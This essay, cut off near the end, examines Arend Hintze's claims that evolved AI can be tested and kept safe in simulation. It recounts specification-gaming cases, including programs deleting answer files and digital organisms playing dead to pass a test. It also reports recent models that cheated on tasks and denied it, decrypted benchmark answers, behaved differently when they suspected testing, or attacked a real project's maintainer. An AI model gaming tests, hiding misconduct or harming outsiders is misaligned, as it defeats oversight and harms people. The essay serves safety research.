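# Arend Hintze on whether evolved AI can be predicted and controlled

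## How Hintze evolves AI and what he says about its safety

In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures, changes them at random and selects among them. Biologists use it to study how evolution works, and engineers use it to design things. A smaller group hopes to use it to reach general intelligence, an AI that can handle the range of problems a person can. Neuroevolution is digital evolution applied to neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units with adjustable connections.

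Arend Hintze, a professor of microdata analysis at Dalarna University in Sweden, belongs to the hopeful group. He previously worked at Michigan State University. According to Dalarna University's *Experts in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, he studies how human intelligence evolved and how to use that knowledge to train AI with human cognitive abilities, and he also works on AI regulation.

In his best-known piece on the dangers of AI, from 2017, Hintze wrote that he was not much concerned about unintended consequences, harmful behaviour that the designers neither wanted nor foresaw, in the AI he was evolving. His view is nearly the opposite of a common worry about evolved AI, which is that nobody designed it, so nobody can say what it will do, explain why it does it, or be sure that the tests covered everything that matters.

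### The evolutionary loop

An evolved network starts as a genome, a string of numbers that encodes it. In a simple case, the numbers are the strengths of the network's connections, called weights. A program generates a population of genomes, often at random, builds a network from each one and uses it to control a simulated creature. A fitness function scores every creature on some task. The program makes more copies of the high scorers' genomes than of the low scorers', and changes a few numbers at random as it copies (mutation). Some programs also mix the genomes of two parents. The copies form the next generation, and the program repeats the process, typically for thousands of generations.

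In *Evolution is at work in computers as well as life sciences*, Hintze (2018) illustrates this with virtual cars. Someone who wants cars that avoid trees, cyclists and guardrails measures the safety of several AI drivers, copies the safest ones with mutations, and measures again. Mutations that improve safety spread through the population.

Nearly all the famous AI systems of the 2020s were trained by a different procedure, gradient descent. It changes every weight in a network slightly, in the direction that reduces the network's measured error.

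If the error for a weight w is (w − 3)², the best value is 3. The program starts at w = 0, where the error is 9 and the slope of the error curve, 2(w − 3), is −6. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope by a fixed fraction of the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the error drops to 5.76. The next step brings the weight to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and anyone who repeats the calculation from the same start gets the same path.

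An evolutionary program changes the weight at random instead of computing a slope. For example, it might make three altered copies of the starting weight, with values of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 and errors of 12.25, 7.84 and 5.29. The program keeps 0.7, which has the smallest error, discards the rest, and mutates 0.7 in the next round. A second run would draw different random numbers and take a different path.

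In this example, the evolutionary program gets slightly further in one round than gradient descent does, but it does so by luck and using three evaluations. In a network with a million weights, a random change to all of them will rarely help much, while the gradient still gives a useful direction for every weight at once.

Evolution's advantage is that it needs only a score, such as the number of crashes or whether a creature starved, and the score doesn't have to follow a smooth error curve. *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (2022) also points out that some evolutionary algorithms change a network's wiring as well as its weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to work out how a network's error changes with each weight, can only tune the weights on its own. Being able to change the wiring suits Hintze and his colleagues, who often evolve Markov Brains, networks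 of on-off neurons joined by logic gates.

Neither procedure produces an explanation of how the finished network works. The evolutionary program kept 0.7 because that value scored best, and gradient descent reached 0.6 by following the slope. With either method, anyone who wants to understand a network of realistic size has to analyze it afterwards.

### Why evolve a mind

Hintze favors evolving AI mainly because he does not want to wait for neuroscience and cognitive science to explain the brain. According to the statement of his lab's aims in Robohub's *Arend Hintze*, a profile from his Michigan State years, our understanding of the human brain will ultimately limit conventional software design. His group would rather use evolution, "the one process that already made cognitive entities".

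Natural evolution produced general intelligence without any engineer understanding it, which is a strong argument that a computer could evolve it the same way. It is a much weaker argument that this would be practical, because natural evolution had a planet and several billion years, and nobody knows how much of that a computer could skip.

Hintze wrote *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016) in some irritation at a White House report on AI. The report had concentrated on machine learning and deep learning, which Hintze calls "the boring kind of AI", and had given evolutionary methods only half a sentence. He sorts machines by what they can represent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, only reacts to the current board, with practically no record of what came before. Self-driving cars have limited memory, since they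 track the speed and direction of other cars for a while but do not store up experience the way a human driver does. Nobody had yet built the other two types. Machines with a theory of mind would understand that other agents have thoughts and feelings that affect how they behave, and the most advanced machines would also represent themselves and so be self-aware.

Hintze proposes letting machines evolve the rich internal models of the world that they need. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that people are bad at programming such models and should therefore build machines that do without them. Hintze agrees that people are bad at programming them, but he would have machines evolve the models rather than do without them.

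Hintze observes in the essay that a purely reactive machine does exactly the same thing every time it encounters the same situation. He considers this good for trust, since people want a self-driving car to be a reliable driver, but bad if they want machines to truly engage with the world.

### The safety argument of 2017

Hintze (2017) makes the argument in *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, published that July. He starts with the *Titanic*, the space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor. Engineers built each by layering many components together. They may have known every component well, but they knew too little about how the components worked together, and a set of fairly small failures added up to a catastrophe.

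Hintze can see AI research falling into the same trap. Researchers take a recent finding from cognitive science, translate it into an algorithm and add it to an existing system. "We try to engineer ..." he writes. So far mistakes have done little harm, because when a system such as IBM's Watson gets something wrong, it merely loses at *Jeopardy!*. But better systems will get more responsibility, and the risk of unintended consequences will rise. Since people make mistakes, he concludes that it is "likely impossible for us to create a truly safe system", and he makes no exception there for evolved systems.

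He then turns to his own work. He builds virtual environments and sets digital creatures tasks of increasing difficulty, and the best performers reproduce. Each generation handles the errors of earlier generations better. In the Scientific American text of the essay, he argues that this raises the chances that researchers will find unintended consequences in simulation and can remove them before the system enters the real world. He also suggests, as a more distant possibility, rewarding machines in the simulation for kindness and honesty. He claims only that neuroevolution "might reduce the likelihood" of unintended consequences. It does nothing to prevent misuse, which he regards as a moral question, not a scientific one.

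Hintze presents evolution as a process that filters out surprises, which is close to the opposite of the claim that evolved AI is less predictable than other AI.

The argument is strongest against the kind of engineering he describes at the start. An engineer who assembles a system from modules can test each one and still miss faults that arise when two of them interact. An evolutionary run scores the complete creature in every generation, so a fault between two parts lowers the score just as a fault inside one of them does. The advantage over gradient descent is much less clear, because gradient descent also adjusts a whole network according to the error of its overall output, and a developer can also test the result in a simulator before release. Hintze does not discuss that comparison in 2017, though it has since become the more important one.

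He also doesn't distinguish between errors that selection removes and errors that a person has to remove. A virtual car that hits a wall scores badly and leaves few descendants, so the fault dies out whether or not anyone is watching. But if the fitness function counts only collisions, a car that never moves gets a perfect score, and cars like it will soon fill the population. Because selection spreads this fault, a person has to notice it and rewrite the fitness function. The unintended consequences that people worry about are mostly of this second kind, so Hintze's argument depends rather heavily on researchers noticing such faults.

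### Fifty to 250 years

The essay ends with superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence and might find that it no longer needs people. Hintze does not say that evolution in simulation protects against this. He asks what argument humanity could give for its own survival and finds it hard to make a compelling one, because humans wage war and pollute their planet. He takes some comfort in the time remaining, which in 2017 he put at "somewhere between 50 and 250 years, depending on how fast AI develops", or 2067 at the earliest.

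His own creatures were then taking what he called baby steps: simple navigation, simple decisions, remembering a couple of bits. AI in general has moved a good deal faster than the estimate would suggest. As *agency and agents*, an essay on AI that acts on its own initiative, describes it, AI systems became capable of hours of work and no longer always need a person to decide what that work should be. In September 2026 Söderlund (2026), in *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for development to slow down, after AI agents hacked a competitor. (The Swedish professor of that headline, who rates the risk as low, is Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University. He and Hintze are different people.)

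None of this establishes when superintelligence will arrive, but forty more years now looks like a high estimate. The systems that prompted this reassessment were trained by gradient descent, whereas Hintze expected his own method, evolution, to lead to human-level intelligence. His comments on safety were about evolved AI of that kind, which still hardly exists.

### The contrary argument, rebuilt from his premises

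Hintze does not write in any of his essays of 2016, 2017 and 2018 that evolved AI will be harder to predict or control than other AI. The following argument for that claim is a reconstruction built almost entirely from things he does say, but the conclusion is not his.

Evolution appeals to Hintze because it doesn't require him to understand the brain, as conventional design would. But he blames Chernobyl and the shuttle disasters on designers who did not understand how their systems worked as wholes, and nobody understands an evolved brain as a whole either, at least when it has just finished evolving. He also wants such brains to have memory and representations of their own, which means giving up the consistent responses that he says make a machine trustworthy. In 2018 he added that evolution can yield systems that are "inherently as open-ended and innovative as natural evolution is". Such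 a machine would probably be hard to predict, because nobody designed it, it may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, and it comes from a process valued for producing novelty.

Others do draw that conclusion about *open-ended* AI, a wider class of systems that keep producing new things without a fixed end point, whether or not they do so by evolution. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) attributes an "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability" to such AI and lists a trade-off between creativity and control among the problems. Hintze praised the creativity in 2018 but did not mention a trade-off.

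The part of the reconstruction about memory is sound. A reactive machine needs one test per situation. A machine that remembers n bits can be in any of 2ⁿ internal states when a situation arises, so a complete test has to cover each situation up to 2ⁿ times. That means up to four times for the creatures of 2017, which had a couple of bits of memory, and over a million times for a machine with 20 bits. Full testing quickly becomes impractical, and tests in simulation then cover only a sample of the cases. But this problem comes from memory, not from evolution. A gradient-trained network with 20 bits of memory poses the same problem, and an evolved network without memory is as repeatable as Deep Blue, as long as its parts do not act at random.

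The part about open-endedness is weaker, because it assumes that an unpredictable process must leave an unpredictable product. Nobody can predict what an evolutionary run will produce, but once the run is over, a researcher can take one genome, stop the copying and mutating, and test a network that will not change any further. The unpredictability of the run then matters little to the safety of the network. This reply fails for evolvable AI, whose components or learning rules can go on evolving while people use it.

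Hintze's position is a little uncomfortable on the remaining charge, which concerns understanding. He could answer that evolution replaces understanding with testing, since nobody understands the whole system but it has survived thousands of generations of trials. That is a respectable answer, and plenty of medicine relies on similar reasoning, but its strength depends on how closely the trials resemble the world.

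### Hintze and Dunn on autonomous agents

Five years after the fears essay, Hintze returned to unforeseen behaviour in an academic article with a darker tone. *Whose interests will AI serve?*, which he wrote with Peter Dunn, an urban planning researcher at the University of Washington, came out in October 2022 and considers AI in large infrastructure such as power grids and roads. Hintze and Dunn (2022) distinguish AI that advises a human from AI that acts by itself. They write that agents of the second kind "will always produce unanticipated emergent behaviours" and that people can control them only indirectly.

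The problem is a gap between the objective function, the measure that designers optimise, and what the AI does. Hintze and Dunn use the term "objective function" broadly, to include a classifier's training data as well as the score in a genetic algorithm, known as the fitness function. Their first example is an AI that runs an electricity grid. Its designers might ask it to maximise the share of renewable power or to keep supply as close as possible to demand, and these goals can conflict. At some point the AI must choose between storing wind power in a battery, which wastes some of it, and selling it at a low price. An observer can see the choice and may be able to see the objective function, but cannot see why the AI chose as it did. Hintze and Dunn say this gap allows surprises such as cheating by AI systems, and conclude that it lets autonomous agents "act in ways that cannot be fully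 anticipated or controlled".

By 2022 Hintze, writing with Dunn, had strongly stated that autonomous AI in general is unpredictable. Their example of a black box is deep neural networks, the mainstream technology, and they do not rank evolved AI as better or worse. They do not mention the 2017 hope that evolution in simulation would catch the surprises.

Their other case involves self-driving cars at an intersection, which they compare to a public goods game. A car that yields is like a player who pays into a common pot, while a car that puts its own speed first is like a player who holds back. The pot then grows and is shared equally among all players. Suppose four players can each put in 1 and the pot doubles. If all four pay, each gets back 2 and is ahead by 1. If one holds back, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and everyone receives 1.5, which leaves that player ahead by 1.5 and the others by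 0.5. An individual always earns more by holding back, so evolution favours it when individual payoff decides who reproduces.

Societies deal with human free-riders through institutions and incentives. Hintze and Dunn doubt that these would work on AI, because they rely on players wanting to increase their own wealth, and an AI's goals are less clear. However, they suggest that designers could include the common good in the objective function and that regulators could restrict what the agents do after development. They also note that AI can often be controlled "in ways that human agents cannot".

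Hintze and Dunn also make an observation that counts against the 2017 argument, though they do not present it that way. Before deploying an AI, developers typically finish optimising it in an environment that contains no other AI decision-makers and whose range of variation they assume to be constant. They leave out other AIs for a practical reason. When several agents learn at once, each one's experiments add noise to the others' training, which may never settle. But the roads and grids that Hintze and Dunn have in mind will be full of other AI agents. A virtual car that evolved on a road without them has never had to decide whether to yield to one, so even a high fitness score gives no information about what it would do.

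## Can unexpected behaviour be found in simulation before use?

Hintze's 2017 argument relies on simulation to expose faults while they are still harmless, but this works better for some faults than for others.

Unexpected behaviour can be harmless. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking if a leg broke. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet ever touching the ground. But the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Designers can also expect harmful behaviour, as when a manufacturer sells a car that it knows brakes badly on ice.

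Hintze's argument depends on harmful faults that no test has revealed. A long list of amusing surprises includes only faults that someone caught, so it doesn't show that evolved AI is dangerous or that simulation catches the faults that matter.

### Four faults and how they came to light

The elbow-walker comes from the preprint *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. Many of the stories are cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its author intended.

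Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. At first he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures now beat the earlier jumps almost tenfold, which surprised him, so he watched them. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot up, without jumping.

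In one experiment, researchers used evolution to repair faulty code automatically. The fitness function rewarded programs whose output came close to the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers read them, they found that the programs were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, which caused the scoring code to give full marks to it and all the others. No one was harmed, but this is the closest of the four cases to real damage because the program destroyed something outside itself.

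Robert Feldt's 1997 case involved a flaw in the simulator. He was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, with a score that favoured low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary program, so the simulated physics came under suspicion. The controllers were using a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force and no stress, and gave a perfect score.

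Charles Ofria of Michigan State University worked with digital organisms that behaved differently when they were being tested. They were small programs that copied themselves, and faster copiers left more descendants. For one study, he wanted to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

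Ofria eventually realised that the inputs in the test environment never changed. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying at all, in effect playing dead. He randomised the inputs, which helped but did not solve the problem. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and half of its kind could then copy faster in the main population. Ofria finally regained control by monitoring the main population instead of improving the test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, as it ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

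### Caught by people, produced by selection

All four stories support Hintze up to a point. The faults appeared inside computers, researchers found them, and the harm was mostly lost time and some embarrassment. Lehman and colleagues report that in the program-repair work, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain tricks eventually produced properly repaired programs. Evolution is also a good way to find bugs in a simulator, and Feldt's experience led him to propose using it to test software.

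But selection had also produced the faults. An engineer would hardly have designed a carrier brake that called for a force large enough to overflow the computer's memory, but the score rewarded it. In Ofria's experiment, the safety test itself selected for organisms that played dead, because playing dead had no benefit without a test to survive. Hintze describes generations that handle errors better and better, but the generations in these experiments got better at exploiting the experimenter's errors.

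Krcah, Feldt and the program-repair team noticed something was wrong because they saw scores that were too good to be true. That is not very reassuring, because if the overflow had improved the braking score by 3%, it would have looked like ordinary progress. A fault that leaves the score unchanged can't be noticed this way, and selection neither spreads nor removes it.

The collection also can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprise is common in digital evolution, but they leave measuring it to future work, perhaps a survey. They asked for good stories, so the collection leaves out faults that nobody has found. Their practical advice is sound, and it relies on people to find the faults. They recommend that researchers look at their evolved creatures regularly, search for loopholes as an adversary would, and supervise evolution carefully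 in safety-critical work.

### How much a clean record proves

Testing every case would take too long, because sensors multiply the number of cases just as memory does. A creature with 40 sensors, each either on or off, can face 2⁴⁰ input states, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, trying each state once would take about 35 years. If the creature also has 20 bits of memory, trying every combination of input and memory would take more than 36 million years.

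In practice, researchers test a sample of situations and hope that it represents the rest. If a network fails in a fraction p of situations, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, this chance is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The network may be much more reliable than that, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to show it. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

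Even this modest guarantee depends on the tests resembling the conditions of use. In another example from the 2018 collection, Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, but they accidentally always presented food and poison in alternation. The evolved networks ignored nearly all their sensor input and alternated between eating and not eating. Such a network would pass any number of tests in that order, and the formula would give a failure rate close to zero, but the network would do no better than chance if the items came in random order.

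The guarantee also fails if the same tests were used to choose the network. Suppose that 1,000 creatures each fail in 2% of situations, and that an evolutionary program tests each one in its own random sample of 300. A given creature has a chance of 0.98³⁰⁰, about 0.23%, of passing every test, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 90%. The program will favour any creature that does, and anyone who applies the 3/n bound to that creature's results will conclude that it fails at most 1% of the time, which is half the true rate.

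So the thousands of generations of trials don't count as independent tests of the winner. Researchers need fresh tests that played no part in selection. But if a network fails those tests and its makers keep evolving and testing replacements until one passes, they have started selecting on the fresh tests too. Hintze's plan involves this kind of repetition, so its last round of tests has to be new.

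### The reality gap

New tests in the same simulator still contain the simulator's errors. Researchers call the difference between a simulation and the world in which a system is later used the reality gap. The gap exists partly because simulators approximate physics so that they can run much faster than real time, which makes it practical to simulate thousands of generations.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computation by advancing time in bigger steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells. During a big step, the bottom of such a creature sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed it back up. These repeated pushes, which a physical copy would not have received, made the creature vibrate quickly across the floor.

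Selection keeps the designs that a simulator's errors help, so scores inside the simulator tend to overstate how well an evolved creature would perform outside it. Harder selection can make the overstatement worse. If the errors had nothing to do with which creatures survived, they might roughly cancel out across designs.

Using real hardware narrows the gap but does not close it. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a physical chip whose wiring a program could rearrange. After 5,000 generations, one circuit could perfectly tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, but it worked only at his laboratory's temperatures and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The road without other AI drivers that Hintze and Dunn worried about has a similar gap, because it leaves out part of ordinary use.

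A developer can, and probably should, vary the temperature, the order of events and the other drivers during evolution. But somebody has to think of each variation first. Ofria randomised his test inputs only after he saw from his organisms' behaviour that the fixed ones were a problem.

### Whether gradient training does better

The derivation of 3/n does not depend on how a network was produced, so it also applies to gradient-trained AI. The problem of the lucky creature applies too if developers choose among training runs by their test scores. Specification gaming is also common in gradient-trained AI. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp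 performance* (2026) describes cases in which a language model, set to find obscure facts on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The program that deleted its answer files beat its test in a similar but cruder way.

*Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, gives a reason to doubt that evolved networks cope better with change, an ability that might still give evolution an advantage. Evolutionary methods usually select strongly on a precise score. This finds good solutions quickly, but they often extrapolate less well, and the approach is poorly suited to agents that must cope with uncertain and changing surroundings. The chapter suggests using very large populations, weak selection and a great deal of time, which is closer to how evolution works in nature.

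The experimental evidence is more favourable to evolution, though narrow. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) compared four evolutionary methods with PPO, a standard gradient-based form of reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding the results of its actions. They set tasks in levels of increasing difficulty, much as Hintze does for his creatures, to test whether a method could build on what it had already learned. They ran ten trials of each condition.

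One set of tasks used logic circuits. In the simpler task, a network had to compute whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd, starting with two bits and receiving another bit each time it succeeded. In the harder task, it had to learn a growing list of logical operations without losing the old ones. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adjusts only weights, solved every level of both. NEAT, which also evolves the wiring, solved the first task but stopped at level 5 of 9 in the second. PPO never got past the first level of either.

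The other set used simulated robots. In a maze, a simple ball-shaped robot had to cross seven stepping stones in the right order. NEAT reached about five on average, CMA-ES about three and PPO one. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method designed to collect varied behaviour, explored the whole maze but scored about as badly as PPO because it did not visit the stones in order.

PPO did not fail for lack of capacity, because it solved the six-bit version of the first task perfectly when Nisioti and colleagues trained it directly on that version, without the easier levels. NEAT did slightly worse than before. When they replaced the ball in the maze with a four-legged "ant", which is much harder to control, NEAT also reached only one stone. They add that they did not try reinforcement learning methods designed for this sort of transfer, some of which might do well, and that more tuning could change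 the results.

The study gives Hintze some support for evolving creatures through graded tasks, at least while their bodies are simple. It is less relevant to safety than the word "transfer" suggests, because the networks kept learning at every new level. A developer who freezes a network before release wants to know how it will behave in situations it never trained on, which neither the stones nor the circuits measure.

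### Systems that recognise a test

Ofria's organisms recognised the test from a single clue, inputs that never varied. Language models have many more clues, and some can reason about them in words. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut and measured how often they cheated. Adding a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large is unlikely to be noise.

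The UK institute had the same difficulty in a more serious setting. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines a July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar opportunity. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

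This drop may be a great improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit it to better alignment, meaning that the models act more as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

A model's suspicions can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The results were in fact fabricated, so it is hard to say what it would have done with real ones.

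The report's advice is to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI found talk of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less trust, because the suspicion may have caused it.

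Hintze's creatures of 2017 had only a couple of bits of memory and could not reason about being tested. The machines with a theory of mind that he hopes to evolve presumably could, since a researcher running a test is another agent to understand. Evolving them in simulation would not prevent this, and if selection acted on the test results, it might favour machines that can recognise a test, as it did with Ofria's much simpler organisms.

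One response is to examine the network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did this using tools that read a model's internal activity. It found that the sense of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made those choices better or worse.

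## Are evolved networks harder to understand than trained ones?

Tools that read a network's internal activity help only if people can interpret the results. The worry that evolved AI is hard to understand combines the claim that nobody can predict which network an evolutionary run will produce with the claim that nobody can explain the network afterward. For the small networks that Hintze and his colleagues study, the first claim is largely true. The evidence for the second is much weaker, and some evidence counts against it.

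### From a genome to a working brain

Most of this evidence comes from Markov Brains, which Hintze, Edlund and colleagues describe in detail in *Markov Brains* (2017). In many versions, the genome is a string of several thousand bytes, whole numbers from 0 to 255. A program reads it from left to right, looking for a particular pair, such as 42 followed by 213, that marks the start of a logic gate. The bytes after the pair specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which neurons it reads and writes to, and what it outputs for each combination of inputs. The rest of the genome has no effect unless a mutation creates a start pair there.

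A gate with two inputs and one output needs four entries, one for each combination of inputs. Here are two such gates:

| First input | Second input | AND gate's output | XOR gate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off |
| off | on | off | on |
| on | off | off | on |
| on | on | on | off |

Suppose the AND gate reads neurons 1 and 3 and writes to neuron 5. If neurons 1 and 3 are both on, neuron 5 will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. All the gates read the current states at once, and their combined outputs form the brain's next state. The program then moves the creature according to its motor neurons, sets its sensor neurons to match the new surroundings, and repeats the cycle. A gate that copies neuron 5 back into neuron 5 gives the brain one bit of memory.

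A single mutation can change what a gate does. If the AND gate's output in the second row of the table changes from off to on, the gate copies its second input. Other mutations make a gate read a different neuron. Still others delete or duplicate a stretch of genome, which removes or adds gates.

Anyone who has the genome can therefore draw the complete circuit. Researchers can also remove one gate, run the task again and see whether the creature does worse. They call this a knockout, after the similar procedure in genetics.

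### Foreseeing which network will evolve

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved simulated creatures called animats. Each had a Markov Brain of at most eight neurons: two sensors, two motors and four in between. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, and the animat moved left or right to catch some sizes and avoid others. In the simplest of the four tasks, it had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

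The researchers evolved 50 separate populations of 100 animats on this task for 60,000 generations. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) reports that only 13 populations reached perfect fitness, and that they did so with different strategies, logic and wiring. Six of the 13 had feedback connections. So knowing the task and the fitness function was not enough to predict whether a run would succeed, let alone what a successful brain would look like.

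Circuits for detecting motion varied even more. The classic design, which Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed in the 1950s, uses two neighbouring light sensors. An object moving to the right triggers the left sensor first and the right one a moment later. The detector delays the left signal and checks whether it coincides with the right one. The other half does the same for leftward motion, and the detector subtracts one result from the other.

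In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) evolved Markov Brains of 16 neurons to detect motion. Of 100 populations, 75 produced a brain that classified all 16 possible input patterns correctly. In knockout tests, the number of essential gates, those whose removal lowered the score, ranged from two to ten and averaged 4.8. The brains had even more gates whose removal made no difference.

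They then wrote a perfect detector by hand and let 100 populations evolve from it. The descendants became more complex, although their scores could not improve. A likely reason is that offspring are mutated copies, so a brain with spare gates has more offspring that still work. Most descendants did tolerate the loss of a gate better than the original, though some tolerated it worse. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues point out that extra gates carry no penalty in their model and that the mutation rate was very high, both of which probably helped extra gates accumulate.

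This is the best evidence here that evolution can make a network harder to understand. Someone studying the evolved detector has to work through gates that a human designer would have left out. Single knockouts only partly solve this, because if two gates do the same job, removing either one leaves the score unchanged. Both then look redundant, although the brain needs one of them.

The variety itself is a weaker objection to evolution, because gradient descent normally starts from random weights too, and different starting weights lead to different finished networks. An evolutionary run is also repeatable, since a program started with the same random seed will produce the same creatures. Nobody can predict the creatures without running the program, but the same is true of gradient training for any network of useful size.

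### Explaining a network that already exists

Even a complete circuit diagram may explain little about an animat's strategy. With eight on-off neurons, its brain has at most 256 states, so a researcher can calculate exactly what it will do at every step. Albantakis says there are "no mysteries". Yet she found the animats' strategies notoriously difficult to summarise. Some animats seem to work out a block's size and direction first and then follow it or move away, but no such description fits every starting position or every solution.

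On harder tasks, the animats evolved networks whose parts depended more on one another. One such task, which required more memory, was to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis and colleagues note that networks made of separate modules are much simpler to understand, but that natural selection does not inherently favor simplicity. Gradient descent does not either, unless a developer adds a penalty for complexity to the error.

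Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, measured how widely a network spreads its information, which is one source of the difficulty. They compared evolved Markov Brains with two types of evolved recurrent network, a plain one and an LSTM (long short-term memory). Recurrent networks feed their state at one step into the next, and an LSTM has extra machinery for storing and clearing memories. Each network had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and each had ten memory neurons, except the LSTM, which had two sets of ten. Out of 400 populations of each type, 154 of the Markov Brains, 130 of the plain recurrent networks and 64 of the LSTMs reached perfect scores.

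In these perfect performers, the researchers measured how much information each memory neuron held about the block's size, location and direction, leaving out whatever the sensors already showed. They also calculated how "smeared" this information was, by adding up the overlap between each pair of concepts in a neuron. The overlap is the smaller of the pair's two values. For example, if a neuron holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location, it scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A neuron that held information about size alone would score zero. A second measure captured how widely each concept was spread across neurons.

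Markov Brains were the least smeared on both measures, and plain recurrent networks were the most smeared. Markov Brains were also the most robust when random values replaced some of the sensor readings. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami suggest that smearing makes a network vulnerable to noise. That is plausible, but they fitted their trend line to only three averages, one for each type of network, and the types differ in other ways too.

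Evolution produced all three types, so it can't explain the difference. The wiring is a more likely explanation. In a plain recurrent network every neuron affects every other, while a gate in a Markov Brain connects only a few. Evolution still helped indirectly, because in 2018 the researchers had no deep-learning method for training Markov Brains. But even in Markov Brains, according to the 2017 introduction to them, information spreads over many neurons and single neurons contribute to many functions.

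### Evolution and gradient descent on the same network

In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) directly compared the two methods on the same recurrent network, which had 4 inputs, 16 recurrent neurons and 8 outputs. The network had to identify a block as small or large, bright or dark, and left or right. The block appeared for two of four time steps, sometimes early and sometimes late, so the network had to remember it. Each method produced 50 networks that performed perfectly.

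Hintze and Adami then measured transfer entropy, which is how much neuron A's present state improves a prediction of neuron B's next state when B's present state is already known. If A behaves like a coin toss and B always copies it one step later, the transfer from A to B is one bit. If B only repeats its own last state, knowing A doesn't improve the prediction, so the transfer is zero.

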